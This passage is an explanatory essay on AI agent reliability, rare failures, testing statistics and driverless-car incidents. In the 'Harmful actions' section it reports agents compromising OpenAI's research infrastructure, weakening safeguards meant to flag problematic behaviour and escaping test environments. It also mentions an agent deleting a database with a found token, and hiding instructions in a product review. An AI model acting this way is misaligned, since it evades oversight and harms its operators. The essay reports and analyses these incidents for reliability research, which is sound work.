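OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. Agents have improved by more than the percentages suggest if researchers now delegate harder jobs, and by less if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent. For example, if a fifth of the jobs were monitoring, at 79%, and the rest were serving code, at 25%, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to three-fifths of the jobs, the rate would rise to 57% with no change in the agent.

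### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's data and figures from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. Naam compares the 80% horizons inside the two companies with the horizons that benchmark scores would predict for models of the same ability. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times too long.

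Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

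Naam argues that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because their designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. METR largely agrees. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

Naam lists three objections from readers, one of which concerns the index used to estimate the benchmark horizons in the comparison. Naam derives these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, rather than measuring them directly. Any error in converting that number into a METR horizon carries over into the ratios. The 26.7-hour horizon is also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

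Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has published less data, and Naam uses little or none of it. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most important evidence from a study of Anthropic's internal progress. If Anthropic's models set the frontier, comparing that frontier with work done by OpenAI's models is unfair. But this affects the ratios of 133 and 177 much more than those of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

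The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. Some of the jobs people delegate can't be done by anyone without more information or another person's permission. If these make up 15% of jobs, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard rate, that shrinks its 80% horizon to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is. A modest share of impossible jobs could therefore account for most of Naam's gap. It would explain much less of the gap at 50%, because an agent can fail half its jobs and still meet that threshold.

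METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a job OpenAI puts at 12 minutes could take one to three and a half hours by METR's measure. That would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about two and seven.

These corrections weaken Naam's case against the forecasts more than his case for caution. Companies will give agents impossible jobs too, and need the agents to recognize them. A fixed share of impossible jobs could also explain why the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, because it would hold back the 80% figure more and more as agents got better at the other jobs. Units can't explain the slower growth, since the same units apply to both horizons.

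### How averages and rare cases can part

The way models are trained is one reason to expect them to improve less on rare cases than on common ones. When developers reward a model for its average success, handling a case that makes up one task in 1,000 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the score. Raising success from 90% to 95% on a kind of task that makes up a fifth of the total adds a full point. Training therefore rewards progress on common cases most, and a model gets better at rare ones mainly when they require the same skills. If the reward records only success or failure, the model is penalized no more for wiping a database than for misspelling a name.

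More capable models can do a task in more ways, including bad ones. A weaker agent than the one that deleted Crane's database might well have reported the mismatched credential and stopped. It took skill to find a usable token and work out the deletion command. The rate of this kind of harm can start near zero, because early agents can't cause it, and rise for a while as agents improve.

People also give a better agent longer tasks, more access and less supervision. If an agent's 50% horizon doubles and its users give it tasks twice as long, its success rate stays the same. The failure rate people see at work may therefore stay flat even though the agent would do much better on last year's tasks.

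### Fewer failures per task, more failures in all

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 50,000 refunds a year and fails badly on one in 10,000, or five a year. A new model fails badly on only one in 100,000, so the retailer extends the agent to all of its shops, which together process a million refunds a year. The agent now fails badly ten times a year, twice as often as before, because the number of refunds rose twentyfold while the failure rate fell only tenfold.

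The retailer is much better off with the new agent. If each refund saves $4 and each bad failure costs $40,000, the old agent saved $200,000 a year and lost as much, while the new one saves $4 million and loses $400,000. Whether everyone else is better off depends on who bears the loss. If the failures send customers' addresses to strangers, twice as many customers suffer, and a newspaper that covers every incident has twice as many to report. A regulator may reasonably care about the number of failures, and a customer deciding whether to use the service may reasonably care about the rate.

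Supervision can affect the number of bad refunds much more. Suppose employees approved the old agent's refunds and caught nine in ten of its bad mistakes, so that only one got through every two years. If the retailer drops the approvals because the new agent is so good, all ten of its bad mistakes each year get through. That is twenty times as many bad refunds as before, even though the new agent is ten times as reliable.

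OpenAI's figures suggest how fast use can grow. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. If the number of tasks rose as much, failures per task would have had to drop by 38% in a month to keep the number of failures steady. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish unaided fell by 30% between March and October. The comparison is loose because, as OpenAI notes, pricier models and harness changes also raise the bill, and because most unfinished tasks do no harm.

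### Harmful actions

The most relevant number for the case against unsupervised agents would be how often each generation of models does something destructive or unauthorized. The evidence on this is mixed. In the Princeton tests, the newest models broke an airline's rules much less often than older ones, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved some of the most advanced agents.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI shut down the service that hosted its training runs on July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. California has since sued OpenAI over agents escaping from testing environments,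 which the state's attorney general says happened at least 80 times.

Better average performance did not prevent these serious incidents. We can't tell from them whether such failures have become more common per task, because none of these accounts gives the number of tasks, and OpenAI's agents do an enormous amount of work. Older agents may also have stayed inside their test environments because they didn't know how to get out.

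Developers can compare two generations of a model by putting both in the same tempting situation and counting how often each misbehaves. They sometimes publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A lower rate for the newer model is good news, but it can mislead if that model gets into the situation more often in real work. Suppose an old agent finds a stray access token in 10% of difficult jobs and misuses it in 20% of those, or 2% of difficult jobs overall. A new agent searches more thoroughly, finds a token in 80% of difficult jobs, and misuses it in only 5% of those, or 4% overall. In a test that begins with the token in plain view, the new agent would misuse it a quarter as often as the old one, but on difficult jobs it misuses a token twice as often.

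### Reliable enough to work alone

Whether failures are falling fast enough depends as much on the job as on the model. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes an estimate that commercial use without supervision requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. Even monitoring training runs, at 79%, falls well short of that range. According to the same passage, a 50% success rate is transformative for someone who checks every result and discards the bad ones.

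A single threshold for success is too simple, though, because OpenAI's measure treats an agent that stops and asks for help the same as one that finishes the job wrongly. Suppose the shop saves $4 when an agent handles a refund correctly, loses $400 when it makes a hidden mistake, and neither saves nor loses money when it passes the order to an employee. An agent that completes 79% of orders correctly and passes on the rest saves the shop an average of $3.16 per order, but one that completes 95% correctly and makes hidden mistakes on the other 5% loses the shop about $16 per order.

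So a new model could succeed more often than its predecessor and still be less fit to work alone, if it makes hidden mistakes on some of the orders that its predecessor asked for help with. The Princeton results suggest this could happen in open-ended research, where some recent models had become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. To check for this, a company would have to count hidden mistakes separately from requests for help. The percentages that EconoTimes reports combine the two.

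Even so, the median OpenAI researcher said they would hypothetically give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their agents. But these researchers can step in when an agent gets stuck, unlike a customer waiting for a refund.

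## Why is it hard to test for rare failures before release?

If a company can't tell from the model's average performance how often its agent will fail badly, it could test for bad failures directly. The shop's break-even rate for a $40,000 failure was about 1 in 10,000, so before release it would want evidence that its refund agent's rate is lower. A test can provide that evidence only if it is much larger than most tests of agents and uses orders that resemble the ones the agent will really get.

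### The rule of three

Suppose the agent handles *n* test refunds without a bad failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the refunds are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

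n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%, and many patients would still worry about a 3% risk. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

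| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |

An agent that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 bad failure in 20,000 refunds, half the break-even rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 refunds without one. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. The shop can allow for one failure, but the test then needs about 47,000 refunds instead of 30,000.

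The test record also applies only to the version the shop tested. If the supplier replaces the model two months later, or the shop repairs the agent after a failure, the old trials are evidence about a somewhat different agent, so strictly speaking the shop must start its count again.

### Small tests and large services

Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

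Suppose a company tests an agent on 1,000 tasks and then uses it for a million tasks a day. If the agent fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that the test shows no bad failure is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%

A service that runs a million tasks a day and fails badly on 1 in 10,000 will have about 100 bad failures every day, even if the testing was done properly. A test of 1,000 tasks with no failures only rules out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, which at that volume would be 3,000 failures a day.

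A larger test is often affordable. If each simulated refund costs 50 cents, 30,000 of them cost $15,000, less than a single $40,000 failure. But a person or program also has to check whether each refund was correct. A checking program that wrongly rejects one correct refund in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms, which an employee could review in a day or two. A program that wrongly approves incorrect refunds is more dangerous. For example, if it checks only card payments, it will approve every two-currency refund that omits the gift balance.

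The shop also can't replace 30,000 different orders with 300 orders run 100 times each. Agents often succeed every time or fail every time at a given task, as GPT-5 did on about two-thirds of METR's tasks, so repeating one order reveals little about the others. For unfamiliar orders, the test is little more informative than 300 trials, and 300 trials without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 1%. Even 30,000 different orders are of little use if they all date from before the shop began selling abroad, because the rule assumes the test is a random sample of future work.

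Testers need far fewer tests for rare cases they already know about, because they can write those cases themselves. If one order in 1,000 involves two currencies, a random sample would need about 300,000 orders to include 300 of them, but the shop could write 300 itself. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, its failure rate on two-currency orders is probably below 1%, so they add at most about 1 in 100,000 to its overall failure rate. However, these tests cover only the situations that somebody has thought of. Koopman (2018) raises the same problem in *Software Risk and Autonomy* about simulations and test tracks for driverless cars.

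### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. METR has only 228 tasks across all lengths, and it finds the very short ones it would need harder to design and to time people on.

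The tasks have to be diverse because an agent could pass 300 similar ones and still fail on a type that wasn't included. Faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If 2% of all the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The choice between Weibull and log-logistic curves would matter even more than it does now, and so would other modelling choices. METR acknowledges that an agent can end up with a shorter 80% horizon when it starts to succeed at some very long tasks, because METR's curve cannot fit the long and short tasks separately.

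The choice of tasks also has a large effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. METR considers this a sign of how noisy the estimates are. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. A 99% horizon would probably be even less stable, because it would depend on a handful of failures.

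### The heavy tail

Tests can also improve an agent, because each failure shows its developers something to fix. How much the fixes help depends on how many kinds of failure there are.

Suppose an agent fails on 100,000 kinds of unusual case, each of which comes up once in 100 million tasks. Together they cause

100,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 failure per 1,000 tasks

If the developers find and fix 100 of these kinds, they remove 0.1% of the failures. Suppose a different agent fails on only 100 kinds, each of which comes up once in 100,000 tasks. It also fails once per 1,000 tasks, so the two agents would look the same in a short test, but fixing 100 kinds would eliminate all of the second agent's failures.

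| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind comes up once in | 100,000 tasks | 100 million tasks |
| Failure rate before repairs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Kinds found in a test of a million tasks | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Failure rate after fixing every kind found | close to zero | 1 in 1,010 |

This follows Koopman's driverless car example, in which repairs made after an enormous amount of test driving lengthen the average distance between dangerous surprises by only 1%. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail. The developers of the agent in the last column would have to test it on about 69 million tasks and make 50,000 separate repairs to halve its failure rate.

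Some kinds of failure are more common than others, so early repairs help most. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reproduces figures from an experiment on conventional software. After the programmers removed one bug, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. After three, it failed on 0.26%, but the next three repairs only reduced this to 0.08%. A team that extrapolated from its first few repairs would have overestimated how much later ones would help. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further, arguing that fixing problems one at a time cannot deal with a long tail at all.

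That conclusion is too strong for agents if one fix can cover many kinds of case. A shop could send every order with more than one form of payment to an employee, including orders with two currencies, two cards, or combinations that nobody has listed. A better model may also handle thousands of rare kinds of case at once. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman also expects that generalizing from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But he warns that a heavy tail could still prevent a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from ever making a car safe enough.

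### When testing would take a million years

Butler and Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 how long it can take to test systems on which lives depend. They considered a flight computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate it would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and these computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

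One possible shortcut is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove each bug, and use the trend to predict how many more they have to find. For the program in the experiment, Butler and Finelli calculated that the team would have to remove 23 bugs. The last would turn up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another shortcut is to combine systems. If two agents each fail on one refund in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same refund only once in a million. The shop could then test each agent on a few thousand refunds and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning for safety-critical software, because separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and an experiment large enough to rule that out would be as impractical as testing the whole system. The same may also be true of AI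 agents. In the vending-machine case, models from three different companies went wrong over the same delivery date.

Most agents do not need the reliability of a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accept that even very low failure rates may be testable in a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. A refund agent is closer to that kind of system. It acts perhaps a thousand times a day, and a company can run thousands of copies in simulation. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated refunds, which is practical. At 50 cents a refund, testing for 1 in a million would cost $1.5 million, and testing for 1 in a billion would cost $1.5 billion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. For a refund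 agent, though, running enough tests is probably easier than making 30,000 simulated orders as strange as real ones.

### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimate the probability that a model will answer each query badly, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000, a tester who tries the request once will almost always see a refusal. But the probability of a bad answer is still higher than for a request the model would refuse a billion times in a row.

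The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, of the kind the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each query's probability of producing the bad answer. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line that relates each probability to how rare such queries are.
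4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line is straight only when *p*, the probability that a query causes a failure, is plotted as −ln(−ln(p)). On that scale, the worst query's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent of the worst query's failure probability by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, that factor is 1.5. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test that tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no failures.

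To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples to forecast how likely the worst query was to produce a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including samples of only 100, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is a more dangerous error than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of using the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

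They also forecast how common the worst kinds of query were in cases where the sample contained none. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. This is impressive, but it may not be accurate enough to decide whether to release the agent. If the shop's forecast is one bad failure in 30,000 refunds and the true rate is six times higher, the shop will see 1 in 5,000, twice the rate it can accept.

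The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries. They also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst in the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive.

The method is also harder to apply to agents. Most of the experiments calculated the probability of a specific answer in one step, but a tester would have to run a whole refund many times to estimate how often it goes wrong. Someone also has to specify the bad outcome in advance. The method extrapolates from requests in the sample that are more likely than others to cause the failure, and a sample may not contain any. If an agent handles every single-currency order perfectly and fails on every two-currency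 order, a sample without two-currency orders gives the tester nothing to extrapolate from. The method seems better suited to failures that become gradually more likely as requests get stranger than to failures with a sharp boundary.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The rarity of a case in ordinary use gives no protection against someone who deliberately sends it to make the agent fail.

Suppose a refund agent pays twice whenever a message lists its order numbers in an odd way, which honest customers do once in 100 million messages. A service with a million refunds a day would make one extra payment about every 100 days, and could reasonably ignore the problem. But a thief who discovers the trick can use it a thousand times in an afternoon and then publish it. However accurately the company measures the failure rate among honest customers, it can't use that rate to estimate how often thieves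 will trigger the failure.

An attacker doesn't need an input that works every time, either. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% chance of at least one success in about 3,000 attempts. A program can easily send that many messages, so the shop could be attacked successfully even if its agent made only one such mistake in 1,000 orders, a rate the shop would be pleased with. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the chance of at least one query producing the harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce it. They also cite earlier work in which the share of harmful requests that got past a model's safeguards rose predictably with the number of attempts.

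Testers can imitate attackers by searching for inputs that make the agent fail, instead of sampling ordinary ones. This finds failures that a random test of any practical size would miss. But Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. For example, a team that spends a month rewording customers' messages may never think of hiding an instruction in a product review that the agent reads. The forecasts Jones and colleagues make don't cover such attacks either, because their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts, as real ones can.

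## What do driverless cars show about rare cases?

Driverless cars are the longest public test of the idea that rare failures can keep a capable machine from working alone. The cars could handle ordinary streets years before any company removed the driver. Cruise, one of the companies that did, lost its service after a single crash. Waymo, another, carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas, though its cars still mishandle some unusual situations.

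Critics expected driverless cars to take a long time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told a seminar in November 2017 that 80% accuracy might be enough for advertising but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017). In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he later blamed edge cases for the cars' slow progress, argued that more complicated domains contain more of them, and predicted the same trouble for automated doctors and all-purpose virtual assistants. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, also expected such cases to cause a very long delay, though he thought many of his readers would live to see human driving disappear.

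### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo around 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described what followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his experience each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

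If each nine takes an amount of work *w*, the failure rate after a total of *W* is

failure rate = 10^(−W/w)

This is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Karpathy gave no failure counts, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there, which would be one nine every 20 to 30 months. METR's trend implied 10 to 36 months per nine for software agents, but both estimates are too imprecise for their overlap to mean much.

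The rule would hold, on average, if all rare cases were equally rare and engineers fixed each kind the first time it came up. Every million miles would then remove the same share of the remaining failures. But some cases are much rarer than others. Suppose 90% of failures come from kinds that each turn up once in a million miles, and 10% from kinds that each turn up once in 100 million. Cutting failures to a tenth would take about 5 million miles, and cutting them to a tenth again would take about 225 million more. A company can still keep cutting failures at a steady pace if its fleet grows fast enough to drive those extra miles.

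### Cruise and the pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car dragged the woman while trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state in which it poses as little danger as possible. Cruise says the software had classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling forward out of traffic makes sense after a light bump from the side. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent found that the software had also misjudged the woman's location and the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. If the software had judged any one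 of these correctly, the car might have stayed where it was.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman explains that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, then failed to detect her under the robotaxi even though her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. Cruise called the robotaxi's initial impact with her unavoidable, but Koopman thinks the robotaxi had several ways to avoid it. He also argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a simple rule requiring a car that hits a pedestrian to wait for a remote employee's approval before moving again.

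Cruise's conduct was a separate failure, because the company did not volunteer information about the dragging to regulators or the press. Its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found no intent to deceive, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm also represented General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

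California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless license on October 24, according to Luu's summary of the investigation. Cruise halted its operations, and the investigations that followed included one by the Justice Department (Carrier Management, 2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

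The crash started the collapse, but it probably didn't cause all of it. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies opened investigations, and Waymo kept operating. The crashes differ in many ways, but secrecy has its own effect, because a regulator can't estimate how often a company's cars fail if it suspects the company of withholding information.

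### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can go, and waits. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee doesn't drive the car, but sends advice on the safest action.

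This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the requests rose far above the usual number at about 5 p.m. and the answers slowed. Some cars sat waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

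The technical fault lay more in how the fleet shared its remote staff than in any one car. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If an outage raises the number to 50, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car waits more than seven minutes for an answer. Remote help works well when cars need it at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, the university's internet law center, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to untangle if the company's software treats each car as independent.

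The delays affected people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to spend time moving another Waymo. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, up from six the previous Saturday, but it concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

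Waymo's conduct was mixed. It published an explanation within days, but city dispatchers were kept waiting on its emergency hotline, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to the city, the hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when Waymo responded only after the mayor sent a text. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on January 9 Waymo declined to tell the regulator in public how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. At the hearing in March it apologized, but it would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has for each remote employee.

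Waymo resumed most of its service the next day, and officials responded to the outage with questions and a hearing. The city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It also objected to the term "edge case". Everyone in San Francisco knows there will be another blackout or earthquake, even if they don't know when, so a company can't use the term to excuse a lack of preparation.

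Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a person, and Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake. The rule Koopman proposed after the Cruise crash is sensible, but applying it to every doubtful situation would produce a queue like the one in San Francisco. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests there. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in the conditions that led the cars to request help.

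### Waymo's record against human drivers

According to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million rides comes up about every 20 days in California alone. Waymo reportedly wants to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If rides grew in proportion, the same situation would come up about every four days.

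Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo researchers, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes per mile with a human rate built from crash records for the same kind of roads in the same areas. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

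The differences are large, and comparing driving in the same areas is much fairer than using the national average. But the human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also left out freeways, where some of the worst recent incidents happened. And it covers too few miles to conclude much about deaths. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles, the figure Vance used to compare people with AI, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

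In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

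The estimate made proving safety through road testing before release seem hopeless. Waymo's present fleet of 4,488 cars could drive that far in under four months at the same pace, but a company gets a fleet of that size by releasing the cars first. RAND also estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Today's fleet would need about nine years of nonstop driving to cover that distance, and Waymo would change the software many times during those years.

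### Repairs that did not last

Driverless cars with a low crash rate can still make mistakes that few human drivers would, and Waymo has had trouble eliminating some of them. US regulators handle such faults through recalls, which for driverless cars are usually software updates.

One fault was that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which are a common sight on school days. Waymo said that it had finished installing a software fix by November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the fix. The update may still have helped, because almost a year had passed and a growing fleet meets more buses, but it didn't end the problem.

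Freeway construction caused similar trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones. On November 5, three more Waymos entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

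Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it stopped freeway service in its other markets too. It then filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for the second recall on November 6, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

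The freeway ban is a much narrower penalty than Cruise's. Waymo still runs its cars on ordinary streets in California, and it can return to freeways once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the fault. A rare failure therefore stopped one part of the service and left most of it running. The DMV imposed the ban even though no one had been injured, which suggests that it, like Koopman, counts a dangerous event against the system even when luck prevents harm.

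### Service before the tail was closed

Waymo could start carrying passengers while many rare cases were still unsolved because it chose where its cars would drive. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may work on its own its operating domain. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo maps an area in advance and expands in stages, from closed courses to phased tests on public roads. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five markets in October 2026. Rare cases still occur in a limited area, such as blackouts in San Francisco, but there are fewer kinds for a car to meet. Limiting the area also lets a regulator withdraw part of the service instead of all of it.

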